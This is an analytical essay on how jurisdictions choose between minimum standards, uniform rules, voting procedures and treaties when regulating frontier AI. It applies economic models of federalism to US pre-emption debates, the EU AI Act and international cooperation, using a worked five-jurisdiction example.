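Governments can fight more about a floor than about a uniform rule, even though a floor leaves them more freedom. The political scientists Gordon and Landa show why in *National Conflict in a Federal System*. In their model, states benefit from one another's strictness and choose either a floor or a single national rule. A strict state can exceed a floor it finds too low, but a lax state must comply even if it finds the floor too high.

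Under a uniform rule, a lax state has to accept a higher requirement to get more effort from the others. Under a minimum standard, the strict states make that effort anyway, so the lax state prefers a lower requirement.

The five jurisdictions show this. When β is 0.25, their favourite uniform rules run from 3 for A to 7 for E, a distance of 4. Their favourite floors run from 2 to 7, a distance of 5. E's favourite is the same in both cases because a floor at 7 would bind everyone. A prefers a floor lower than its favourite uniform rule because it can rely on D and E.

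Positive spillovers cause the difference. If β were zero, the distance would be 4 for both kinds of rule. Gordon and Landa also find that stronger spillovers move the states' favourite floors further apart.

However, a floor doesn't always divide states more than a uniform rule. The comparison depends on how many states would go beyond it. Let α be how much a state values strictness, with α(L) for a lax state and α(H) for a strict one. Their favourite floors are further apart than their favourite uniform rules only if:

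(share of states that would exceed H's favourite floor) ÷ (share that would exceed L's favourite floor) < α(L) ÷ α(H)

Suppose the strict state values strictness twice as much as the lax one, so the right side is 0.5. If 60% of states would exceed the lax state's favourite floor and 10% would exceed the strict state's, the left side is about 0.17 and the floor is more divisive. If 40% would exceed the strict state's favourite floor, the left side is 0.67 and the uniform rule is more divisive, because the strict state can also rely on others to exceed the floor and so wants a lower one.

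Gordon and Landa also measure how much a state would gain from shifting the existing rule slightly in its favour, which indicates how hard it would fight for the change. Suppose the five jurisdictions already have a rule at 4.5, with β at 0.25. Lowering the rule benefits A at a rate of 2 per unit if it is a floor and 1.5 if it is uniform. Raising it benefits E at a rate of 0.75 if it is a floor and 2.5 if it is uniform, because E can be as strict as it likes under a floor. A floor therefore gives the lax side more reason to fight than a uniform rule does, and the strict side less.

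Which effect is larger depends on the strength of the spillovers and the level of the existing rule. In a version of the model where two states spend resources fighting over the rule, they spend more in total under a floor if spillovers are strong enough and the existing floor is high enough.

In the model, every state prefers a minimum standard to a uniform rule set at the same level, including the states that push hardest for a lower level. More conflict between states therefore doesn't make the minimum standard a worse choice.

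### Federal pre-emption in the United States

Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law. A federal AI law that overrides only weaker state rules sets a floor, while one that also overrides stricter rules works like a uniform rule. As of December 2026, Congress had passed neither kind of law.

| Attempt | Effect on stricter state rules | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Would have blocked them | Senate removed it from a budget bill, 99 to 1 |
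| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | A federal task force challenges them, and states with "onerous" laws lose some broadband funding | Signed |
| House draft, June 2026 | Three-year pre-emption | Draft |
| Federal Trade Commission statement, July 2026 | Treats them as overridden where they conflict with federal regulation | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bars new state duties for developers in three areas | Under revision |
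| Representative Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Lets them stand | Full text not released |

Most of these attempts would restrict states with strict rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's view that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state laws. Colorado weakened its law before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it, so a legal threat may change a state's rules even if the federal government's legal theory is wrong.

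In Congress, the dispute over state AI laws has moved towards a federal minimum standard. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the June draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze on state AI laws in a House discussion draft, according to Broadband Breakfast. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan published an outline that replaces this bar with what she calls "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only less protective state laws.

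The five jurisdictions show how much this change could matter. Suppose the federal rule is 4.5 and β is 0.25.

| Federal rule at 4.5 | A | B | C | D | E | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States may not exceed it | −3.125 | −0.875 | 0.375 | 0.625 | −0.125 | 2 |
| States may exceed it | −2.625 | −0.375 | 0.875 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 3 |

The floor wins a majority because E opposes the uniform rule but supports the floor. Every other jurisdiction also does better by 0.5 than under the uniform rule, because D and E stay stricter. On these assumptions, no state should prefer a uniform rule to a floor set at the same level, even if it wants no federal rule at all.

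One reason some people still want a uniform rule is the cost of complying with many different rules, which the formula leaves out. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, told a panel on December 1 that the real question was whether there was "a harmonized national approach or not". Schruers argued that inconsistent requirements are especially expensive for smaller businesses. A floor wouldn't solve this problem, because states could still add different duties on top of it.

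Another reason is that states don't bear all the costs of their own rules, although the formula assumes they do. Illinois's audit requirement, for example, applies to companies mostly based in California. These companies might slow down their work or charge customers outside Illinois more. If the costs to other states outweigh the safety benefit to them, the spillover is negative, and those states have a reason to want a ceiling.

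A minimum standard also requires someone to decide which state laws are more protective. This is easy when one law adds a duty to another, as Illinois did with its audit requirement. It is harder to compare a state law that protects whistleblowers with a federal law that instead has higher fines. A court could reach different results depending on whether it compares the laws duty by duty or as a whole.

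The duties in a federal floor determine which states it would bind. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from a Washington think tank, compares nine frontier AI frameworks, including six American state bills and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It finds four duties in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. A floor with only these four duties would change little in California, New York and Illinois, and would mainly affect states without such a law.

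Mandatory outside audits are more contentious. CSIS reports that legislators included them in the California and New York bills but later removed them. A federal minimum standard with audits would therefore impose a new requirement in those two states. If the standard left audits out, Illinois could keep its own audit requirement, which it would have to drop under a uniform rule without audits.

The new Congress makes a minimum standard more likely than it was a year ago, though this is a political judgement and not a result of the model. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, but say it is unclear what form AI legislation will take. At the December panel, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose own AI bill failed this year,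 opposed broad pre-emption but accepted a federal role in catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

Gordon and Landa's model only partly fits this dispute. It predicts that lax states will resist a high minimum standard more than strict states resist a low one. But so far, the federal executive and the technology industry have led the opposition to strict state rules. A minimum standard high enough to bind most states might change that, but none is in force yet.

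### How far EU member states may go

The EU AI Act is closer to a uniform rule for member states than to a minimum standard. According to its first recital, the act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". A company may do more for safety than the act requires, but a national government usually can't force it to.

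The act makes some exceptions. Member states may adopt rules that protect workers better when employers use AI, and stricter rules on police use of remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition in public places. They also keep their powers over national security. The EU treaties also let member states deviate from common market rules, but only under narrow conditions and with the European Commission's approval.

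None of the act's own exceptions lets a member state add general testing or audit duties for frontier models. Only the Commission can enforce the act's duties for providers of general-purpose models, so a strict member state can't make up for a lenient Commission by enforcing them itself.

A member state that wants stricter rules therefore has to persuade the others to change the act. Illinois needed only its own legislature and governor to add a yearly audit, but EU law would probably prevent a national parliament from requiring the same audit of frontier developers.

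## Counting the gains from having the same rule

The EU stops its members from adding duties to the AI Act mainly so that companies can sell the same AI system in every member state without the expense of meeting different rules. This reason for a common rule would apply even if one country's safety effort did nothing to protect another.

A developer that releases a model in several markets may have to repeat a test because two regulators want it done differently. It may have to file two reports on one incident, with different deadlines, or hold the model back in one market until its lawyers understand the local law. These costs can exist without any safety spillover. Suppose two countries require equally good incident reports in incompatible formats. Neither country's choice makes the other less safe, but both would save money if they used the same format, whichever it was.

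Identical laws don't remove all of these costs. If California and New York passed the same act word for word, a developer would still file with two agencies unless each accepted the other's paperwork. A difference in strictness may cost very little, since a company that tests for ten weeks to satisfy one government has also satisfied another that asks for four. The expensive differences are probably conflicts, such as when one law requires a company to publish a test result that another requires it to keep secret.

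### When everyone wants alignment but not on the same rule

Loeper (2011), in *Coordination in heterogeneous federal systems*, studies jurisdictions that all want their rules to be closer together but disagree about where they should meet. A companion paper, Loeper (2008), in *Contractual Federalism and Strategy-proof Coordination*, sets out a payoff for this situation. In its simplest version, scaled to match the earlier formula for A to E, it is:

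payoff = −½ × (own strictness − *t*)² − ½ × *k* × (average squared difference from all five rules)

The first part is, as before, the loss from having a rule other than one's own *t*. The second part is the loss from differing from the others, weighted by *k*. The average includes the jurisdiction's own rule, which differs from itself by zero. There are no safety spillovers yet, so β is zero. Each jurisdiction would most like all the others to adopt its own *t*.

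Without an agreement, each one now weighs its own taste against the cost of standing apart, and chooses:

own strictness = (*t* + *k* × average *t*) ÷ (1 + *k*)

In the earlier example with preferences of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, if *k* is 1, every jurisdiction moves halfway to the average of 4. A goes from 2 to 3 and E from 6 to 5 without any negotiation.

| Arrangement at *k* = 1 | A | B | C | D | E | Total loss |
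|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each stays at its own *t* | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Separate decisions | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| Best plan for the group | 3.33 | 3.67 | 4 | 4.33 | 4.67 | 3.33 |
| Uniform rule at 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

When countries decide separately, their rules end up a little too far apart, because country A counts what it saves by moving its rule closer to the others but not what the other four countries save. Separate decisions still do better than the uniform rule, which removes differences worth keeping.

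The uniform rule never does better than separate decisions, however harmful differences between rules become. The total loss from separate decisions is 5 × [1 − 1 ÷ (1 + *k*)²], which is below the uniform rule's loss of 5 for every *k*. With *k* at 9, the five governments choose rules between 3.8 and 4.2 and lose 4.95. As differences become more harmful, governments bring their rules closer together on their own, which leaves less for a central rule to correct.

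In practice, a uniform rule would often be worse than the one in the table, because a majority picks the median, while separate decisions approach the average as *k* grows. Loeper concludes more generally that, contrary to the usual view, separate decisions become optimal when coordination becomes very important.

A majority may want the uniform rule anyway. In the example with preferences from 2 to 6, B, C and D all prefer a rule at 4 to separate decisions once *k* exceeds 1, because their preferences are close to 4 and the rule moves A and E closer to them. With *k* at 3, these three gain a combined 0.31 or so, while A and E lose about 0.31 each. No value of *k* makes A or E prefer the rule.

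The American state laws on frontier AI look a bit like a case of voluntary alignment. Illinois copied most of its act from California and New York, though no federal law required it to. But legislators also copy to save work, and Illinois added an audit requirement even though that made its law different.

### When the result fails

Loeper's strongest result, that separate decisions are better however large the costs of differing are, requires those costs to be symmetric. Suppose a large market prefers a rule of 6 and doesn't care what a small neighbour does. The neighbour prefers 2, but loses ½ × 3 × the difference squared when their rules differ, because its companies need the large market. If they decide separately, the large market stays at 6 and the neighbour moves to 5. The neighbour loses 4.5 from leaving its preferred rule and 1.5 from the remaining difference, 6 in total. Under a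 uniform rule at 4, each would lose 2, so the pair would be better off by 2, though the large market would refuse.

Costs in AI are probably closer to this case than to the symmetric one. A developer in Singapore needs European customers more than a European developer needs Singaporean ones. A government may also have no reason to change its unusual rule if companies elsewhere bear the costs, as they mostly do with Illinois's audit.

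Two regulators may accept the same set of test results only if their requirements are identical, in which case a country that moves most of the way toward the other's rule saves nothing. Loeper also covers such all-or-nothing gains, but with a weaker result. If a common standard makes some jurisdictions better off, it makes at least one other worse off. The total benefit could still be positive, but the losers would have to be outvoted or compensated.

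Safety spillovers change the picture more. In the five-jurisdiction example, alignment brings the rules closer together but leaves their average at 4, so it does nothing about governments that count only their own residents. A common rule can raise the average. Adding the costs of differing to the earlier condition, the best uniform rule raises the group's total only if:

β(*n* − 1) > σ ÷ (1 + *k*)

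With *k* at 1, β has to exceed about 0.18 instead of 0.35. At a β of 0.25, a uniform rule at 5 now leaves the group 1.25 better off instead of 2.5 worse off. The vote is still three to two. So compliance costs are a reasonable argument for a common rule if it also makes the group more careful, but a weak one if it only makes the rules identical.

### Why not write a tailored plan?

The best plan in the table beats both separate decisions and the uniform rule, but it depends on what governments say they want. Loeper (2008) examines the consequences of relying on these stated preferences.

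If a central authority applies the best plan to the preferences that jurisdictions report, each jurisdiction gains by exaggerating, since that pulls everyone's rules towards the one it prefers. In the example, A ends up claiming to want 0.5 and E claims to want 7.5. The authority then assigns rules of about 2.8, 3.4, 4, 4.6 and 5.2, and the total loss is 4.27, compared with 3.75 if there were no plan at all. Voters who elect extreme representatives would have the same effect.

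Loeper then looks for procedures in which no jurisdiction gains by misreporting its preferences. A vote on a uniform rule is the only such procedure that also prevents groups from gaining by misreporting together, treats jurisdictions with the same preferences alike and favours no particular level of strictness. More flexible procedures are possible if groups can gain by misreporting together. But for two jurisdictions with symmetric costs, any such procedure that favours no particular level never does better in total than separate decisions, and does worse whenever the two jurisdictions' preferences differ.

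*When does coordination require centralization* (2008) reaches a similar conclusion about companies in which division managers know local conditions and headquarters doesn't. As coordination becomes more important, managers communicate better with one another and worse with headquarters. Letting managers decide can therefore work better even when coordination matters far more than adapting to local conditions. Regulators who share information directly may have the same advantage over an international body that collects national positions, though governments bargain over more than managers do.

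### Voting on a permitted range

A federation can limit differences between its states' rules without abolishing them by setting a floor and a ceiling. Loeper (2010), in *Federal directives, local discretion and the majority rule*, models a federation that chooses this range by majority vote. Citizens vote first on the range's width and then on its position, and each state then chooses its rule within it. Loeper finds that majority voting produces rules that are too tight, as it does with the floors that Crémer and Palfrey studied, and that voters don't adjust states' freedom enough to how much states gain from having similar rules.

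This can happen even when alignment is worth very little. Suppose the five countries again want 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, *k* is only 0.01, and they vote separately on a ceiling and a floor.

| Proposal | Who votes for it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling at 4 | A, B, C | They keep their rules, and D and E come closer |
| Floor at 4 | C, D, E | The floor doesn't make them stricter than they already are, and A and B come closer |

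The floor and the ceiling each pass by three votes to two, whichever is voted on first, and together they amount to a uniform rule at 4. Compared with no agreement, C gains 0.01, B and D lose about 0.5 each, and A and E lose about 2 each. Four of the five countries end up worse off, even though each vote was in the voter's interest whatever the result of the other vote. A single vote between the combined package and no agreement would avoid this.

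In Loeper's model, the range also oddly shifts in the opposite direction to the preferences of voters away from the median, so a group with some very strict members gets a laxer range.

| Preferences | Winning range |
|---|---|
| 3, 3.5, 4, 7, 9 | 2 to 4 |
| 0, 1, 4, 4.5, 5 | 4 to 6 |

The median is 4 in both groups. In the group with two very strict members, the median jurisdiction wants the ceiling at 4, because that brings the strict members as close to it as possible without constraining its own rule. The two lax members agree, since they want low rules from everyone. In the group with two very lax members, the same reasoning puts the floor at 4. In both groups, the range therefore leans away from the outliers.

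### The Brussels effect

Companies can also bring about a common rule. If a large market regulates strictly and making separate product versions is expensive, a company may follow that market's rule everywhere. This is usually called the Brussels effect, after the seat of the EU's main institutions. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give the example of Apple, which switched its chargers to USB-C worldwide after the EU required it.

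The Brussels effect changes what happens if a vote on a common rule fails. Suppose developers apply E's rule of 6 in all five jurisdictions, with β at 0.25 and no cost of differing. The table compares a uniform rule at 5 with this outcome and with the earlier one, in which each jurisdiction got its own *t*.

| Gain from a uniform rule at 5 | A | B | C | D | E | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
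| If each would otherwise have its own *t* | −4 | −1.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 3 |
| If all would otherwise have 6 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 3 |

The rule still wins three to two, but now the lax jurisdictions support it and the strict ones oppose it. A would rather have no rule stricter than 2, but if it will get 6 anyway, 5 is an improvement. A government that dislikes regulation might therefore join talks on a common AI rule mainly to weaken the one it already imports.

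It is hard to say how far this has happened with the EU AI Act. The best evidence that it has is the code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can voluntarily follow to show they comply with the act. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed it. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta had refused, and no major Chinese developer had signed.

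A company that signs the code shows that it means to follow it for models it sells in the EU. Some of its duties are more likely than others to benefit people elsewhere. When a developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities, the results also apply to the copy it sells in Ohio, so the benefit spreads almost automatically. A developer can much more easily limit a label or a content filter to European users. The code may have no effect on models that the company never sells in Europe.

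Companies can also respond to a rule by staying out of the market. Lancieri and colleagues point out that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Europeans then wait longer while everyone else gets the model without the EU's conditions, which is roughly the opposite of a Brussels effect. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because a company that expects to launch in Europe later may still build the model with European rules in mind.

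Governments can spread a rule too, by copying it, and few have copied the AI Act. CEPA, a Washington think tank, found the following:

| Country | Response to the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Norway | Incorporating it into national law |
| Peru | Two laws that echo it, with doubts about oversight |
| Brazil | A similar bill passed the senate in late 2024, after industry had weakened parts of it |
| Canada | A similar bill, stuck in parliament |
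| South Korea | Shares its language on risk and transparency, but requires no outside audit and caps fines at about €21,000 |
| Switzerland | Rejected its approach in favour of targeted changes to existing laws |
| Australia, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, UK | Lighter approaches |

Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, which shortens the list further. CEPA offers several explanations. The act combines product safety, fundamental rights and voluntary codes in a way that even EU lawyers struggle to follow. It also came before international efforts such as the G7's had settled, and it makes companies pay for assessments before they have sold anything.

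Much of this concerns the act's rules for AI in areas such as hiring, and is less relevant to frontier models. American state laws resemble the act's frontier duties more closely, but the states may have taken these ideas from companies' existing practice rather than from the EU.

CEPA also suggested that a single highly publicised failure could turn governments towards the EU's model. Australia, one of the countries with a lighter approach, has since planned binding rules in response to the Medicare breach. Its 2027 legislation will be a fairly good test of CEPA's suggestion, because the government needs a template quickly and could take one from the EU or California.

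### Four ways regulatory competition can end

*AI Regulation* lists the Brussels effect as one of four possible outcomes of competition between governments. When rules differ, companies can play governments off against each other, and governments that try to prevent this may split the market.

| Outcome | What it looks like | When it is likely |
|---|---|---|
| Separate regimes | Each jurisdiction has its own rule and tolerates some evasion | Compliance is cheap and companies gain little from selling one product everywhere |
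| Harmonisation | Treaties, mutual recognition or joint rule-making | Differences have become expensive and governments' interests are close enough |
| One jurisdiction's rule everywhere | Companies apply a strict market's rule worldwide | A large market acts early, separate versions are expensive and other powers don't push back |
| Fragmentation | Separate products for each market, or none at all | Governments value control over their own AI more than the savings from a shared market |

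Countries usually stop keeping separate regimes when their differences become more costly. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of merger control, where a single authority could block a large international merger. This was costly enough that competition agencies brought their review rules closer together through the OECD and the International Competition Network. That convergence is now weakening as governments care more about industrial policy and strategic autonomy. So harmonisation can break down even when compliance costs stay the same, if governments come to value deciding for themselves more highly.

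The outcome also depends on enforcement. When a company evades a rule, the government can tolerate the evasion, which keeps separate regimes going, or extend its law to conduct abroad. If it extends its law, the company has to comply or leave, as Google and Meta left China rather than accept its censorship rules. The strict rule spreads if the company complies and finds it cheaper to make one product for all markets than two, but the market splits if many companies leave.

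Fragmentation may not last everywhere either, because allies might form clubs with common rules to avoid losing the savings from a shared market. Lancieri and colleagues worry most about companies persuading governments to harmonise on weak rules, and they cite tech companies' influence over the Irish privacy regulator as a precedent. A single lax rule would eliminate duplicate tests and conflicting reports, but it would leave the world less safe than five different rules would.

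They expected "strategic fragmentation" in the near future, with each government insisting on its own rules in the areas it cares about most, such as computing infrastructure and training data, and cooperating where common rules are clearly beneficial. Their evidence included the proposed ten-year moratorium on American state AI laws, which failed. American state rules have since been more numerous and more similar than they expected.

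Their forecast is more plausible between countries. If it is right, governments will align first on duties that save companies money and take little control away from governments, such as using a shared format for incident reports. The savings from having the same rule are unlikely to be large enough to bring about a common limit on which models a country may train or release.

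## Applying the decision procedure: votes, vetoes, payments and membership

In the votes so far, all five jurisdictions had to follow the result. That assumption is realistic for American states under a federal law, and mostly for EU members, but no majority of countries can make the United States or China adopt a testing rule. The United Nations General Assembly votes by majority, but most of its resolutions are only recommendations. So a rule with majority support may still have no effect, depending on who has to agree to it and whether the others can refuse.

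### Who has to agree

This example uses the same five jurisdictions, with preferences of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and β at 0.5. The table shows what each procedure would allow if no jurisdiction pays another.

| Procedure | Who has to agree | AI forum | What could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Three of five | None with binding powers | A uniform rule at 6 |
| Qualified majority | Four of five | EU | A floor at 4.5, but no uniform rule |
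| Unanimity | All five | OECD | Neither a uniform rule nor a floor |
| Open treaty | Only those who join | Council of Europe's AI convention | A deal among three, with a different level for each |
| Bilateral agreement | Both parties | US–China talks | A small deal between two |

In the EU's Council, where national governments vote, a qualified majority requires 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. With five equally populous jurisdictions, that means four votes. No uniform rule gets B's vote when β is 0.5, but a floor at 4.5 does, because B gains about 0.4. A loses 2.1 and has to comply anyway. A higher voting threshold therefore doesn't always block a common rule, but it may change the rule's form. The Council used this procedure to adopt the AI Act jointly with the European Parliament. None of the other forums in the table has produced a binding rule for frontier developers.

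Under unanimity, A can veto any rule. No uniform rule satisfies all five countries until β reaches 1.25, when A is just as well off under a rule of 7 as without one. *The Politics of Global Public Goods* (Harstad 2024) shows that unanimity also gets harder to reach as a group grows. If each country independently has a 90% chance of gaining from a proposal, the chance that all of them gain is 59% in a group of five, but only 6% in a group of 27. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, decides by mutual agreement. Its AI principles, adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024, are not legally binding, which probably made agreement much easier.

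No country can veto an open treaty, but members can leave one by one. Suppose C, D and E sign a treaty with a uniform rule at 6, while A and B stay out. C loses 2 at home by moving from 4 to 6. When the rule covered all five countries, C gained 4 from the others' extra strictness. Now only D moves, by one unit, and C gains just 0.5 from that, so C is better off leaving. Without C, D would have to move from 5 to 6 and gain nothing in return, because E wants 6 anyway. D therefore leaves too, and E is the only member left, even though the same rule wins a binding vote by three to two.

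A treaty that requires each member to go beyond its own preferred level does a little better. Harstad uses nearly the same payoff formula and assumes that members choose whatever is best for them as a group. With five members and β at 0.5, each becomes two units stricter and gains 2. But a member that leaves gains 3, because the remaining four still become 1.5 units stricter each. Only groups of up to three members are stable, whatever the value of β. Many real treaties are much larger, and Harstad notes that other formulas can give very different numbers, so the incentive to leave is a more reliable result than the limit of three members.

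The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe may also join. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day. The convention binds only those that ratify it, and takes effect once five have done so, including at least three Council of Europe members. It exempts national defence, and each party may either apply the convention's duties directly to companies or address their conduct in another way. A country can therefore join without requiring any particular test of a frontier model.

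Neither party to a bilateral agreement can be outvoted, and no other country can block it. If two of the five countries each become half a unit stricter, they gain 0.125 each, while each of the three outsiders gains 0.5. But the parties' gain grows with the square of β, and the United States and China probably affect each other's safety far more than an average pair of countries does. Axios reported in September 2026 that, after a summit between their presidents, the two countries had agreed to hold a "super intelligence" dialogue, with a channel for AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November. An agreement to talk and to warn each other is much easier to accept than a common level of strictness.

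### Paying the reluctant

When β is 0.5, A and B lose a total of 6 under a uniform rule at 6, while C, D and E gain a total of 11. Payments of 6 would cover A's and B's losses and still leave the other three with 5 to share. Harstad points out that the payment can be a concession on another issue instead of money. For AI, that could mean access to advanced chips or to confidential test results.

A and B would probably ask for more than their losses. In the bargaining model Harstad uses, the delegates who negotiate all gain the same amount.

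| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the rule alone | −5 | −1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Payment, if delegates share their voters' views | +6 | +2 | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| Final gain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Payment, if A's delegate values the rule at −8 | +8.4 | +1.4 | −1.6 | −3.6 | −4.6 |
| Final gain of the voters | 3.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A's voters more than triple their gain by sending a delegate who dislikes the rule more than they do. Suppose B's voters do the same and send a delegate who values the rule at −4 instead of −1. The five delegates' values then add up to −1, so they reject a rule that would have given their voters a total gain of 5.

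Knowing this could happen restrains voters only slightly. Suppose five countries expect to gain 1 on average, and an unexpected change in the rule's cost could raise or lower everyone's gain by up to 2. Delegates who share their voters' views would reach a deal 75% of the time. In Harstad's model, each country sends a delegate who values the rule 2.4 less than its voters do, and the chance of a deal falls to 15%. In general, choosing delegates this way divides the chance by the number of countries, so paying for consent is least promising in a worldwide negotiation.

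Even so, payments help in this example, because A would otherwise always use its veto. They would make agreement less likely if the most reluctant country expected to lose only 1 and the average gain was still 1. Without payments, voters would then have no reason to send a tough delegate, and all five countries would agree 25% of the time. Allowing payments would lower this to 15%.

Majority voting gives voters a reason to send delegates who are more willing to agree. A coalition that needs only some of the countries will pick those that are easiest to win over, and it may impose burdens on the others. A country that sends a very reluctant delegate therefore risks being left out. Harstad finds that the best voting threshold balances this risk against the temptation to bargain hard. If the majority can impose heavy burdens on the minority, the threshold should be higher, because countries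 would otherwise be too eager to join the coalition. Sovereign states are usually well protected against such burdens, which favors a lower threshold, provided they comply at all.

Payments also cause delay when governments don't know each other's preferences. *Harmonization and Side Payments in Political Cooperation* (Harstad 2007) models two countries in this position. Tailored policies and side payments let an agreement fit local conditions better, but they also create conflict and therefore delay. Waiting hurts a government more if it gains a lot from an agreement, so a government can hold out to show credibly that it gains little. It has much less reason to hold out if both countries must follow the same rule and payments aren't allowed. Harstad therefore finds that uniform policies are efficient under some conditions and that prohibiting payments is efficient under others.

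The five-jurisdiction example shows roughly how long a tailored plan is worth waiting for. When β is 1.5, a uniform rule at 10 benefits all five and gains the group 85 a year, if we read the payoffs as yearly. The best tailored plan gains 90, ignoring the upper end of the scale. Over ten years, the tailored plan is worth waiting for only if the extra negotiations take less than about seven months. When β is 0.5, the tailored plan gains 10 a year and the uniform rule only 5, so the tailored plan is worth waiting almost five years for. But at that β, A and B would refuse a uniform rule unless they received payments. Harstad's case for simple agreements is therefore strongest when everyone already gains from the simple version.

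### Referendums and elected representatives

The outcome also depends on who decides within each country. *The Political Economy of Policy Centralisation* (Redoano and Scharf, 2001) compares two ways of deciding whether two countries should set a common policy. In its model, most voters in one country want a high level of a public good, and most voters in the other want a low level. If the countries agree to a common policy, each country's leader has an even chance of choosing it.

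Under direct democracy, both countries first hold a referendum on having a common policy and then elect their leaders. Voters in the reluctant country may vote no because they know the keener country will elect a leader who wants a high level. Under representative democracy, the elections come first and the leaders decide whether to adopt a common policy. The keener country's voters can then elect a leader who wants as low a level as the reluctant country does. This reassures the reluctant country's leader, and the two agree on a common policy.

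Elected representatives therefore centralise in some cases where referendums would fail, but the common policy ends up at the level the reluctant side prefers, not halfway between the two sides. In an AI treaty between a strict and a lax country, both would adopt the testing requirement the lax country prefers. That requirement can still be stricter than the one the lax country would choose alone, because tightening it now also brings more effort from the partner.

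The mechanism requires voters to choose a government partly for its effect on negotiations with other countries. Few voters are likely to do this over AI testing, and the formal model has only two types of voter. The mechanism is more useful as a warning against holding a referendum before anyone knows who will set the common rule, because voters would have to accept a risk that they could judge better later. Rota-Graziosi also argues for holding the referendum after the negotiations.

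### When a majority can bind a minority

Some international organisations decide by majority, although nobody can force their members to comply. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2003; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2006), Maggi and Morelli explain when majority voting can last under these conditions. In their model, countries face a long series of yes-or-no decisions without knowing in advance which side they will be on, and a common action works only if every country takes part. An outvoted country complies if the future cooperation it would lose by refusing is worth more to it than what it would gain now.

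Suppose five countries vote on one common rule after another. Supporters of a rule gain 0.5 if it passes and opponents lose 0.5, and each country is equally likely to be for or against. Under majority voting, a country gains about 0.09 per decision on average, six times as much as under unanimity. If it refuses to comply after losing a vote, it avoids the 0.5 loss once, but all cooperation ends. Complying is worthwhile only if the country values each decision at least 84% as much as the previous one.

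The frequency of decisions therefore matters. If governments value next year's gains at 95% of this year's, majority voting survives when the group decides something at least every three years. If it decides only every four years, outvoted countries would rather defect, and unanimity is the best rule the group can sustain. A government also cares less about future decisions if it expects to lose office soon or to leave the organisation.

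Maggi and Morelli also find that majority voting is easier to sustain among countries with similar preferences. Such countries can more easily agree unanimously, but they also gain more from future cooperation, so they have more to lose by defecting. Payments to outvoted countries also help sustain majority voting, unless countries are too impatient. A group may use majority voting when little is at stake and unanimity when a lot is, as the EU roughly does. Over time, organisations should move from unanimity to majority voting, as the International Standards Organization did in the 1970s, and not back.

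For frontier AI, the model suggests starting with frequent technical decisions. A group of regulators that votes every few months on reporting formats or test procedures gives each member many chances to win. A vote to prohibit a type of AI model would be rare and would harm the losers more, so they would have more reason to ignore the result.

The assumption that countries don't know which side of future votes they will be on fits AI poorly. The United States and China can expect to bear most of the burden of almost any rule on frontier developers, while countries without developers can expect to bear very little. A country that expects to lose most votes gains little from future cooperation, so it has less reason to comply with today's decision. Sustaining cooperation also requires other countries to notice when one defects, which depends on verification.

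### Who joins a union

In the model of international unions by Alesina and colleagues, countries receive spillovers only as members but must adopt the level that the median member prefers. The members are therefore countries with neighbouring preferences, close enough to the median to gain more from cooperation than they lose by giving up their own choice. Stronger spillovers make the union larger, and greater differences in preferences make it smaller.

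Reserving the spillovers for members greatly lowers the β at which countries want to join. All five countries, A to E, then want to join under C's favourite rule once β reaches about 0.21, compared with 1.43 when outsiders also benefit. Confidential test results and warnings about dangerous model behaviour would suit such a union, because members can withhold them from others.

Existing members don't always welcome a new one, because although it brings more spillovers, it may also move the median and with it the common rule. A majority therefore admits a single candidate only if the median changes little. Two candidates from opposite ends of the range are easier to admit together, because they leave the median where it was. If admission requires unanimity, the member furthest from the candidate decides. A union of strict countries could therefore keep out a lax country with an important AI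 developer, even though that country's participation would make them safer.

In *The Political Economy of International Unions* (Alesina, Angeloni and Etro, 2001), a union that centralises many policies attracts fewer countries than one that keeps to a few core policies. Suppose a union of the five countries first covers warnings about dangerous models (β = 0.3), then considers adding a rule on labelling AI-generated content (β = 0.05). C chooses the level in both cases, and only members benefit.

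| Gain from membership | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings only | 1.12 | 3.82 | 5.52 | 6.22 | 5.92 |
| Labelling only | −1.58 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.52 | −0.78 |
| Both | −0.46 | 3.94 | 6.34 | 6.74 | 5.14 |

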